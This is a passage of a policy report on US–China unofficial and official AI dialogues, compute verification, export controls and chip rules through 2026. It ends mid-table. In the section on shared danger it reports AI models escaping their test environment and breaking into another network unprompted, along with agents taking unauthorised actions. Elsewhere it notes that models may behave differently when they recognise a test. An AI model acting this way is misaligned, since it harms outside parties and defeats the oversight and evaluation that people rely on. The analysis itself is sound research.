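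In both Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists took their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS reports that the officials in Beijing expressed enthusiasm, but this is the organisers' own impression, and officials who like the idea of a red line may not want data centres inspected. The organisers describe no similar meeting with American officials.

### A dialogue with the chip industry in the room

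None of the Shanghai signatories is listed as working for a chip maker. But people who know the chip industry have taken part in a Track II dialogue on the digital economy, run by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund. At its eighth round, in Beijing in October 2025, the Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, the dean of Peking University's school of integrated circuits, and an executive from a group that makes silicon wafers.

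The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), which sets out the delegations' recommendations to their governments, treats chips mainly as a trade issue. Both sides expected American restrictions on the most advanced AI chips to continue. They proposed a joint technical mechanism to clarify which exports need a licence for national security reasons, and a process for removing companies and technologies from control lists. They did not propose that either country check the other's chips, data centres or training runs.

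Two of the delegations' ideas come close to verification. One is that governments consider "technological tools to trace supply chains", which the delegations hoped would make it cheaper for companies to comply with the rules. A system that follows a chip from the factory to its buyer would supply much of the data for a chip registry and help Washington find smuggled chips. Chinese companies might therefore welcome tracing if it got them licences faster but oppose it if it were used to count the chips they already have. The delegations did not address this conflict in their published text.

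The other idea is that neither country should carry out cyber-attacks on the other's AI data centres. To keep such a promise, each government would need to know which buildings it covers. India and Pakistan, which promised in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. A similar exchange would be a first declaration of AI data centres, though a state could leave a secret site off its list if it valued secrecy over protection. The lists would also give each side a set of targets if the promise failed.

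The delegations also had trouble with vocabulary. They reported that the Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security" and does not match what Americans mean by AI security, which centres on weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control. A promise of inspections "for 安全 purposes" could therefore cover model testing, protection against hackers, or both. The delegations did not try to settle the matter, and thought that making the two countries' evaluation methods compatible was more realistic in the near term than uniform standards.

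They also wanted leading AI laboratories and safety experts to hold a separate high-level dialogue on losing control of AI systems, protected from pressures in the wider US–China relationship. If it included people who run large clusters, that dialogue would be a better place to discuss verification than a meeting about trade.

### The Track 1.5 dialogue

The China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue has the best access to people in power. The Asia Society, an American non-profit, hosts it with the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, which manages the party's foreign relations. Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026) reports that about 40 people attended the third session, on 25 August 2026. According to China Daily (2026), the American delegates had met Wang Huning the day before. Wang is a member of the Politburo Standing Committee,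 the small group at the top of the party.

Officials from Chinese government departments and local governments attended, while Global Times describes the Americans as coming from strategic and business circles. If that description is complete, the dialogue was Track 1.5 on the Chinese side and closer to Track II on the American side. The Chinese government would have learned quickly of any remark about inspecting data centres, but someone would have had to relay it to the US government.

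Participants discussed cooperation on AI along with trade and political trust. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) adds that the channel had previously proposed measures for technological cooperation, but does not specify them. No published account of the session mentions compute or verification.

Most of what outsiders know about this dialogue comes from the Chinese side. *中美举行1.5轨对话 围绕新时代中美务实合作交流* (2026), a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, summarises the International Department's press release. The release includes AI, between medicine and food security, in a list of fields for cooperation that it attributes to the American delegates. AI is not in the corresponding list from Liu Haixing, the head of the department, which includes trade, health, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement. The press release is not enough to show that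 the Americans were keener to discuss AI, especially since the host paraphrased their words.

Wang Yiwei, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, told Global Times that the format lets participants discuss sensitive subjects and pass feasible proposals to decision-makers. That is plausible, but a general meeting of 40 people about the whole US–China relationship is unlikely to produce a technical proposal.

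### How far each channel has gone

| Channel | Meetings | Access to officials | Published work | Closest approach to verifying compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | 14 rounds by June 2026, the first in October 2019 | Former officials take part | Parallel glossaries, principles for military AI, research reports | Compared terms, but for weapons and AI risks |
| IDAIS | Oxford 2023, Beijing and Venice 2024, Shanghai 2025 | Scientists met senior Chinese officials after two meetings | Four joint statements with signatories | Named verification as a goal and listed possible methods |
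| Digital-economy dialogue | Eighth round in October 2025 | Former officials take part; recommendations go to both governments | Consensus agreement with delegates' names | Suggested tracing supply chains, to make trade easier |
| Track 1.5 dialogue | Established in 2023; sessions in June 2024 and August 2026 | Chinese officials take part; a top party leader met the Americans | Press releases | None in public |

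On the public record, IDAIS has come closest to verification of the four dialogues. It has discussed methods, though without first agreeing on terminology. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is the only one with a working procedure for comparing terminology, but it has not applied that procedure to compute. The other two have not named verifying compute as a goal.

The resources for a serious attempt at verification are spread across all four channels. IDAIS includes scientists who have called for verification research, and Brookings and Tsinghua have experience with definitions. The digital-economy dialogue attracts people from the chip industry, and the Track 1.5 dialogue can get a proposal to the top of the Chinese system. A group that wanted to test a network tap on a rack of chips would need most of these resources, as well as hardware engineers, who are scarce in all four channels.

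Besides these four channels, a number of Track II dialogues have continued quietly, according to Xiao and colleagues, and some may have covered chips or data centres in private. Even for the four, outsiders see only what participants agreed to publish. IDAIS lists verification among the session topics in Venice, but outsiders don't know who objected to what, or whether a Chinese scientist explained which kinds of inspection Beijing would never allow. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams have published little about most of their 14 rounds.

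The absence of public reports is stronger evidence against joint tests of verification equipment than against private discussions of verification. Two engineers can talk about chip inspections over dinner without anyone else knowing. A joint test usually needs hardware, sponsors, visas and perhaps an export licence, and its organisers would probably want credit for it. Suppose an observer starts with a 50 per cent chance that one of these channels has discussed checks on data centres in some detail, and a 10 per cent chance that one has tested equipment. Suppose also that organisers would keep quiet about 80 per cent of such discussions but only 20 per cent of such tests. Hearing nothing should then lower the first probability to 44 per cent and the second to about 2 per cent. These inputs are guesses, and a small test on rented chips in Singapore might be easier to keep secret than they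 assume, but a hidden discussion still seems much more likely than a hidden test.

The engineers who ran pilots on real chips name no Chinese partner. It is also hard for a dialogue to recruit Chinese specialists because, according to the Berkeley workshop, the field hardly exists in mainland China.

### What organisers were advised to discuss

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, published two guides for organisers of such meetings. The first, from October 2023, suggested compute as a topic. In it, Guest and colleagues outlined a plan for participants to debate, in which governments would license the largest training runs, require safety evaluations before a model's release, and track clusters of AI chips. They thought a dialogue could help determine whether the plan was desirable and feasible.

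The second guide, *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), was more cautious. It asked what Americans and Chinese could discuss without leaking sensitive information. Guest and Williams worried that participants might spread the know-how for building more dangerous systems or reveal how capable their country's systems already were. Participants could reveal capabilities by accident. For example, if an engineer mentions that her company has begun testing its models for help with biological weapons, her listeners may conclude that the models have become good enough to need the test.

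Guest and Williams recommended seven groups of topics, including developers' safety practices, national regulation, red lines and model evaluations. They also suggested discussing what it would mean to comply with an existing red line, and whether AI needs institutions like the IAEA. Their summary does not list compute verification as a topic.

Guest and Williams's two tests can still be applied to verification. Participants could discuss how to recompute a published model's work on an ordinary chip without revealing much. They would reveal more by describing their own companies' clusters, since the number of chips and their utilisation are two of the four numbers needed to calculate training compute. Guest and Williams also advise against discussing a safeguard in detail if the details would help people get around it. This rule matters less for treaty equipment, because if both sides insist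 on examining the equipment, a check that depends on a secret design would be useless to them.

The practices of several dialogues match much of this advice. IDAIS invites people from third countries, which Guest and colleagues hoped would make a meeting look less like a contest between two powers, and its participants have spent much of their time on red lines. Brookings and Tsinghua chose neutral places to meet and wrote glossaries. The similarity does not prove that the guides had much influence. Fynn Heide, who helped write the first guide, also co-founded the Safe AI Forum, so some of the advice and some of IDAIS's practice came from the same person. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began four years before either guide appeared.

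Some dialogues departed from the guides' advice. Guest and colleagues suggested that meetings on safety avoid concentrating on military uses of AI, because people tend to see national security as a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but Brookings and Tsinghua made military AI their main subject and found several points of agreement. Guest and Williams were unsure whether American export controls on China belonged on a Track II agenda at all, but the digital-economy dialogue made them one of its main topics. Neither meeting collapsed as a result. This is mild evidence that unofficial participants can handle more sensitive subjects than the guides assumed, and compute verification may be one of them. The recommendation to discuss tracking clusters has had the least visible effect. The closest any of the four dialogues has come to it in public is the Venice phrase about declared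 training runs.

### The charge that it is only talk

Many people doubt that these meetings achieve anything. They often complain that the same well-disposed people meet every year and sign statements that nobody in the room would oppose. Guest and Williams report that some American policymakers also object that Washington has to make concessions just to get China to talk. Participants know about the criticism. One segment of Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026), a podcast with Chinese scholars and an Alibaba researcher who have taken part in such talks, is titled "Is Track II dialogue merely talking?"

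The complaint about the same people is partly true of IDAIS, judging by who signed its statements. Of the 32 people who signed the Shanghai statement, 21 had signed at least one of the three earlier statements. The 11 newcomers included a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry.

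The channels also overlap. The Berggruen Institute helped fund the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and the founding chair of the Tsinghua centre, signed three of the four IDAIS statements. The China centre at Brookings is named after John Thornton, the Asia Society co-chair who attended the Track 1.5 session. Similar conclusions from several of these dialogues should therefore count for less than if the dialogues were independent.

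Guest and colleagues describe a trade-off in which new participants create more relationships, while repeated meetings of the same people create stronger ones. Stronger relationships probably matter more for verification, since a Chinese engineer is unlikely to explain a data centre's weak points to someone she has just met. Inviting the same people each time is a bigger problem if they lack the necessary skills. For example, a group of computer scientists and former diplomats could meet for years and still not know whether a seal on a server can be forged.

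The complaint about agreeable statements is harder to dismiss. In their 2025 agreement, the participants in the digital-economy dialogue recommended preserving and increasing the number of Track II dialogues, because they considered official contacts on these subjects inadequate and thought unofficial ones were often the only place for a substantive exchange. But participants in a dialogue tend to favour more dialogue. Red lines are also easy to endorse when nobody has to say how inspectors would check them or which company would have to let the inspectors in.

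Participants have offered several replies. Xiao Qian argues that the exchanges are valuable because they reduce misunderstanding, even if they attract no headlines. Reducing misunderstanding could matter a great deal in a crisis, when one government has to decide whether an incident involving the other's AI system is a malfunction or an attack. In the Brookings podcast, Edelman says that nobody wants a conversation for its own sake, and that the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than trust. Hass says its progress has been uneven over seven years, with some meetings seeming to achieve nothing and others bringing sudden gains.

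Hass's description may well be accurate, but it could be used to defend any fruitless meeting, since a breakthrough might always come at the next one. Stronger evidence would be a case in which an unofficial idea demonstrably became policy. The best candidate is the principle that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Brookings and Tsinghua had agreed on before Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed it in November 2024. The order of events suggests influence, but officials could easily have arrived at such an obvious principle themselves.

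The channels' work on compute has not become more specific so far, and this is a fairer test than their influence on governments. The IDAIS scientists wrote about chips and training runs in 2024, but the summary of their 2025 statement mentions neither. Brookings has added ten terms to its glossary since August 2024, none of them about compute. The critics are largely right about compute, although nobody set up these channels to verify it. A joint paper reporting that a proposed check had failed would be a good answer to the critics, because people who only want to agree with one another have little reason to write one.

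## Why each government might accept or refuse verification

Unofficial dialogues can prepare a check, but only governments can open data centres to it. Supporters of verification rely on an argument with five premises, though few of them write it out in full:

1. Advanced AI poses a serious danger to both countries.
2. The danger would shrink if both held back in some agreed way.
3. Neither government will hold back just because the other has promised to.
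4. Checks can be accurate enough to take the place of trust.
5. The secrets and advantages each government would give up are worth less to it than the safety it would gain.

A government can refuse verification by denying any one of these, and Washington and Beijing often deny different ones.

### A shared danger

Recent accidents support the first premise. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), OpenAI models escaped their testing environment in July 2026 and broke into another organisation's network without being told to. A few weeks later Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on American models. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), Dong Ting, a fellow at the Tsinghua centre that holds the dialogue with Brookings, cites that report as a warning for everyone.

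Officials most readily discuss a narrower danger together, which is that nonstate actors could obtain AI models. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the two countries would work on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". A sceptic can answer that each country should do this for itself, since Washington does not need to inspect Chinese data centres to guard American models.

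But one country's carelessness can harm the other. If a company in Hangzhou published a model that could help someone make a pathogen, a terrorist anywhere could download it. Washington therefore has an interest in what Chinese developers test before release, and Beijing has a similar interest in whether American laboratories keep control of their AI agents. This argument supports checks on safety testing at least as much as it supports limits on compute.

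### Whether holding back would help

Restraint can also delay defences. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair their systems. If every developer had stopped a year earlier, those weaknesses would still be there for someone else to find. Developers in other countries might also continue while American and Chinese developers waited.

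Supporters can reply that an agreement could limit the training of larger models while letting defenders keep using the models they already have. They can also reply that other countries would need time to catch up, because the two rivals have most of the necessary compute and supply chains. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the second premise depend on the details of an agreement that nobody has drafted, and a badly designed limit could leave the danger about as large as before.

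### When a promise is enough

The third premise comes from a familiar problem in game theory, the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies it to AI companies and countries. Suppose one government gives the possible outcomes these scores:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
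|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **It races** | 4 | 1 |

A government scores one point more by racing than by not racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival reasons the same way, both race and get 1 point each, although both could have had 3 if neither had raced.

If a check catches cheating with probability p, early enough for the other side to start racing too, cheating on an honest rival scores 1 when the check works and 4 when it fails, or 4 − 3p on average. Keeping the agreement scores 3, so it is the better choice when p is above one third. If winning the race alone scored 10 instead of 4, the check would have to work more than 78 per cent of the time.

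The scores are invented, but they illustrate two different reasons for refusing verification. Better checks may persuade a government that refuses because it distrusts its rival, but a government that would rather race than see both sides hold back has no reason to sign, even if the checks are perfect.

Some promises need no checking. MacCarthy and Schonander point to the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country thought this policy sensible whatever the other did. The naval withdrawals of 1991 also went ahead without joint verification. The third premise is therefore too broad. It applies best to promises a government would be tempted to break, such as a cap on its largest training runs.

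### Accuracy and cost

Today's checks probably could not support such a cap, because the equipment for declared sites is unfinished and the methods for finding hidden sites are even weaker. Dong, who favours verification, concedes that the inspection record of arms control offers limited guidance. Developers update AI models quickly, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The counterargument is that a more limited agreement needs less rigorous verification. For example, two governments that agreed to report the size of their largest data centres could tolerate errors that would undermine a cap on training.

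The fifth premise is probably the hardest for both governments to accept. Monitoring equipment could expose model weights, and the ways of preventing this still need testing. An equal cap would also stop the United States from extending its lead and China from overtaking it by building larger clusters, so each government could sincerely believe that the same cap favoured the other.

Some American proposals would not limit both countries equally. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants agreements that would limit Chinese AI development to some extent and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. A Chinese official would notice that McGuire calls the American constraints modest. Joint tests on a published model would be an easier first step, because they would not limit either country's development.

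### Chinese views

Dong makes one of the clearest Chinese cases for verification. Dong thinks the two countries should cooperate before they rebuild trust, not after, as people often suggest, since Cold War inspections began without trust. Dong wants scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere to decide together which capabilities to test and what evidence a developer must provide. Systems could keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, and cryptography could prove facts about those records without revealing the model's weights. Because models change, Dong wants the checks to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed" rather than a single certificate.

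Much of this resembles the logs and sealed audits that engineers have proposed for declared data centres. But Dong writes about the behaviour of models and does not propose counting chips or capping training runs, so the article does not show Chinese support for a compute limit.

Dong also argues that American safety vocabulary has come to serve industrial policy, citing terms such as "frontier threshold" and "safety case" (a developer's structured argument that its system is safe enough to use). American institutions write most of the standards, and access to the resulting models depends more on "geopolitical camps" than on safety records. Some evidence supports this. The programme that gave outsiders access to Mythos grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request. However, when the US government restricted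 Anthropic's newest models in June, its order covered foreign users in general, so allies lost access too.

The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, collects other opinions from around the time of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai is open to exchanging methods for testing models and reporting incidents, but says China would not accept review or compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua centre calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow projects, such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation. Both positions allow for joint work on verification but would rule out an American inspection system that China was merely invited to join.

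These scholars do not speak for their government, whose own statements pair safety with development. President Xi told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July that AI should drive "shared prosperity and common security", and he has said it must stay under human control. China's ambassador in Washington has spoken of checking the brakes before setting off.

Chinese officials are much blunter about another country slowing China down. After new American chip rules in November, a foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries", in the wording of Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He was objecting to limits imposed by Washington, so his statement doesn't settle whether Beijing would accept limits on both countries. But a proposal that both should "slow down" would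 remind Chinese officials of the policy they already complain about. They might be more open to a proposal that the two countries confirm each other's safety tests.

### American views

Bessent has argued that the United States can talk to China about AI because it is ahead, and that keeping the lead is "of utmost importance", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). In November he called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On the scores above, he seems to prefer winning the race to a draw. Better inspection equipment would not change the mind of someone with that view, but a serious accident at an American laboratory might.

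Other Americans doubt that China would keep an agreement. In a 2026 memorandum, the White House accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. Smugglers have also brought large numbers of banned chips into China. This record is a good reason not to rely on promises, so it supports verification unless one believes the checks would also fail. It is weaker evidence that Chinese companies would break an agreement their own government had signed, because buying a chip that Washington has banned is not a crime in China.

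Many Americans oppose trading chips for promises about safety. MacCarthy and Schonander say Washington should not even consider selling China more powerful chips in return for limits on China's open models. McGuire disagrees with them about bargaining but also wants to keep export controls out of the talks. One practical reason is that chips already delivered would stay in China even if Beijing broke its promise. By May the Commerce Department had reportedly approved sales of up to 75,000 H200 chips each to about ten Chinese companies. Washington could release the chips in stages as inspections succeeded, but Beijing would then be accepting inspections under the threat of losing its supply.

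The strongest American demand for verification tools has come from inside the AI companies. On 28 July 2026, AI workers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives. The signatories were worried about AI systems that automate AI research, and argued that society might need "the option to buy time". They wrote that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for setting the pace (reprinted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

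The statement did not call for anyone to slow down yet. This wording probably attracted people who would disagree about when to stop. It also makes the statement a direct argument for research on verification, since a pause that nobody could check would be of little use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped with the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development.

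The signatures don't commit any company to opening its data centres, and a Chinese reader might reasonably be suspicious. In May, Anthropic published a report warning that Chinese laboratories could use gaps in export controls to get within months of American models. Ten weeks later, some of its employees asked for tools to manage the pace of all frontier AI development. The two positions are compatible, but to Beijing they may look like a plan to hold China back and then keep it behind. Chinese engineers would have more reason to doubt that if they helped design the tools.

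### Exchanging practices without bargaining

MacCarthy and Schonander want officials and technical experts from the two governments to meet regularly and explain how they test models for a short list of risks, such as cyber-attacks and help with biological weapons. Neither government would make its safeguards conditional on the other's. They call this approach "parallel", a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Red lines could come later, once the exchanges had restored some trust.

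This approach has a good chance of surviving a bad year in US–China relations, because neither side can accuse the other of breaking a bargain. It would also spread useful methods quickly. If a Chinese laboratory learned a better way to keep an AI agent inside its test environment, Americans would be safer whether or not they received anything in return.

It does little about the race, however. Suppose both delegations explain their safety tests, and each laboratory then skips the slowest test because it fears that its rivals are doing the same. Neither delegation would have lied, but they wouldn't find out that the test had been skipped. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests something in between, a crisis-management mechanism in which the governments define red lines on matters such as cyber operations. MacCarthy and Schonander think even that is too ambitious for now.

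Verification research could still begin within MacCarthy and Schonander's format. Demonstrating how to repeat a published model's calculation is a technical practice, and watching it commits nobody to accepting inspections. They still disagree with Dong about order, because they would build trust before discussing limits, while Dong would first build the tools for checking so that less trust is necessary. A joint test of equipment fits both plans, since it could produce those tools and perhaps some trust.

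### Export controls

Export controls complicate this work because Washington already collects information about Chinese compute, and it does so in order to restrict it.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export H200s and similar chips to China, and began reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The conditions, published in the Federal Register, limit shipments of a product to China to half the number shipped to American customers. Buyers must also screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The chips have to pass through the United States for testing, and the Fudan authors write that this increased Chinese fears of tampering and back doors. By late May Nvidia had not delivered any H200s under the approvals.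 In November Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's wish to build its own chips.

Chinese officials had already raised concerns about back doors. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The agency cited calls by American lawmakers for chips with tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the agency published no technical evidence that they did.

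US lawmakers did propose requiring exported AI chips to have a means of verifying their location, in the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025. That summer the House Foreign Affairs Committee was considering periodic checks instead of continuous ones, according to Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, and trade groups still called the requirements burdensome.

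Engineers also suggest location checks as one tool for verifying a treaty. A signal placing a chip in Shenzhen would be evidence for an American prosecutor under the bill, but under a treaty the same signal could simply confirm an entry in China's declaration. Beijing has little reason to accept location checks under a treaty while it expects them to be used for prosecutions. The two countries could run the timing servers together and agree not to use the results to enforce export controls, but American politicians would find that promise hard to make.

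The November 2026 rule widened the dispute from chips to computing services. BIS released it amid a scandal over Nvidia chips that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is suspected of diverting to China. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. For an H200 this is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would need a little over a year to perform 10²⁵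 FLOP.

Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Tencent's 15,000 rented B200s would be about 45 times the threshold. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned users.

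Suppliers are supposed to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, including who owns them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that a data centre's refusal to provide enough information counts as a warning sign. A treaty verifier counting chips by user would need almost the same records. But Washington is collecting them to cut off Chinese customers, which gives those customers a reason to hide behind intermediaries. The rule may therefore increase the documentation on foreign compute but make it less reliable.

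Its legal basis is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests it doubted that its existing powers covered it. The House has passed such a bill, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

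China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted with its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Chen Hong, a professor in Shanghai, attributed the rule to "technological containment" and to struggles between American departments, in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. His claim about departmental struggles has some support in the BIS press release (2026), which states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although BIS is part of the Commerce Department. President Trump still defended sales of less advanced chips as "a good thing", as quoted in CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

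Chinese negotiators see American chip policy as something to verify. The Fudan authors call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. Keeping export controls off the agenda, as many Americans recommend, may prevent a pointless argument in the meeting, but the Chinese participants will still judge the Americans by what BIS did that week.

### What engineers may legally exchange

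Suppose the engineers Cole and Chen want to test a network tap on one server with eight H200s. Shipping the server to Beijing would require an American export licence. If they rented it in Singapore instead, its computing power would be about 1 per cent of the remote-access threshold, and an American company could probably own it under the exception for American users. They would still need a lawyer to confirm this.

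American export law covers some technical information and software as well as goods. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign engineer can count as an export even inside the United States, so the conversation may need a licence even if the server does not. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual precautions. Cole would check the sanctions lists for Chen's university and look for possible military links. He would also consult the Commerce Control List, which includes some encryption software. This matters for a network tap because much of the equipment around it encrypts and decrypts data. The export rules generally don't cover publicly available information, so publishing the design first would remove many of the difficulties.

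Cole and Chen would also be safer with an open model that both can already download. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used a rarely invoked power to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic withdrew them from the public. The department later lifted the restriction on one and limited the other to approved American users. The November rule abolished a separate export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created, but the June order shows that Washington can still restrict a particular model at short notice.

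Chen faces different risks. China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law-enforcement agency, and security reviews apply to exports of what the state considers "important data". It is unclear how these provisions would apply to a joint inspection body. The 2023 revision of the Counter-Espionage Law covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", which could include the layout of a large data centre. The State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, also protects some unclassified official information. Chen may not know in advance which facts he can safely mention, so he has good reason to say less than the law allows.

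He can avoid most of the danger by keeping real data centres out of the test. The server can run an open model on invented customer requests, using a network layout the two engineers design themselves. They would learn little about a working cluster of 10,000 chips, but they could learn whether the tap records traffic correctly and whether either of them can fool it, which is enough for a first experiment.

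### Whether the research helps a rival

Even legal cooperation could strengthen a rival. Bucknall and colleagues examine four risks of joint research on AI safety: it could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than its partner, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols are easier to cooperate on than shared infrastructure or model evaluation.

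The first two risks are low for verification because it mostly confirms what an operator has already claimed. A method for confirming that a training run used 10²⁵ FLOP does not reveal how to train a better model, whereas an evaluation might reveal that a model can design a new weapon. Bucknall and colleagues mention, as an exception, that mathematical methods for proving facts about a system may reveal properties its developers did not know about.

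The greater risk is that verification could expose chip designs and security systems. Engineers need to understand a chip in detail to build a check into it, and inspectors might notice a data centre's security systems while they count its servers. Repeating a calculation exactly on other hardware requires knowing how the original chip rounds numbers, so Huawei might reveal something about its chips' design if it helped American engineers reproduce their results. Verification equipment that does not depend on the type of chip would reduce this risk.

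A dishonest partner could also put a back door into the verification equipment so that its own data centres passed every inspection. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the equipment in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. But public development would also show a potential cheat which flaws had not been fixed.

The judgement is qualitative, and it comes from people with an interest in cooperation. One of the two lead authors works for the Safe AI Forum, which supports IDAIS, and another author, Yoshua Bengio, is an IDAIS convener. But they do not claim that cooperation is harmless, and they have a useful precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The locks made Soviet weapons safer without making them more powerful, and the early versions were simple enough to explain without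 giving away other secrets. A network tap tested on a public model could meet the same standard, though a monitor built into Nvidia's newest chip probably could not.

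## From unofficial talks to official negotiation

If Cole and Chen showed that a check on AI chips worked, each government would have to decide what to do with the result. The obvious place to take it is the official AI dialogue, which the two governments have so far used mainly to discuss how they would warn each other about accidents.

### Official talks, 2024–2026

Presidents Biden and Xi authorised official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and delegations from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the Chinese side. His American counterparts were Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, and Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy,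 translated the Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the talks.

China had sent a specialist in US–China relations, while the United States had sent technology specialists. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the relationship, as earlier climate talks had done. Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. China's science and industry ministries, its planning commission and its internet regulator had only supporting roles.

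Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". In the Brookings podcast, Hass calls the talks "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda.

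A Chinese press release that August pointed to a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. That round had still not taken place two years later. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) described the Geneva meeting as the last official AI dialogue between the two countries.

The presidents did reach an understanding in Peru in November 2024, but accounts of it differ. The Los Angeles Times reports that they agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech news portal Centrum.cz, gives the more common and narrower version, that the decision to use nuclear weapons must remain in human hands. Command and control also includes warning sensors and communications, so a country that used AI to analyse radar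 signals could break the broader promise while keeping the narrower one.

Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but found them uninterested. Their attitude changed in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. The American and Chinese accounts of the three summits that followed do not match closely:

| Summit in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
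|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A fact sheet on trade, Iran and North Korea, with no reference to AI | The leaders agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI |
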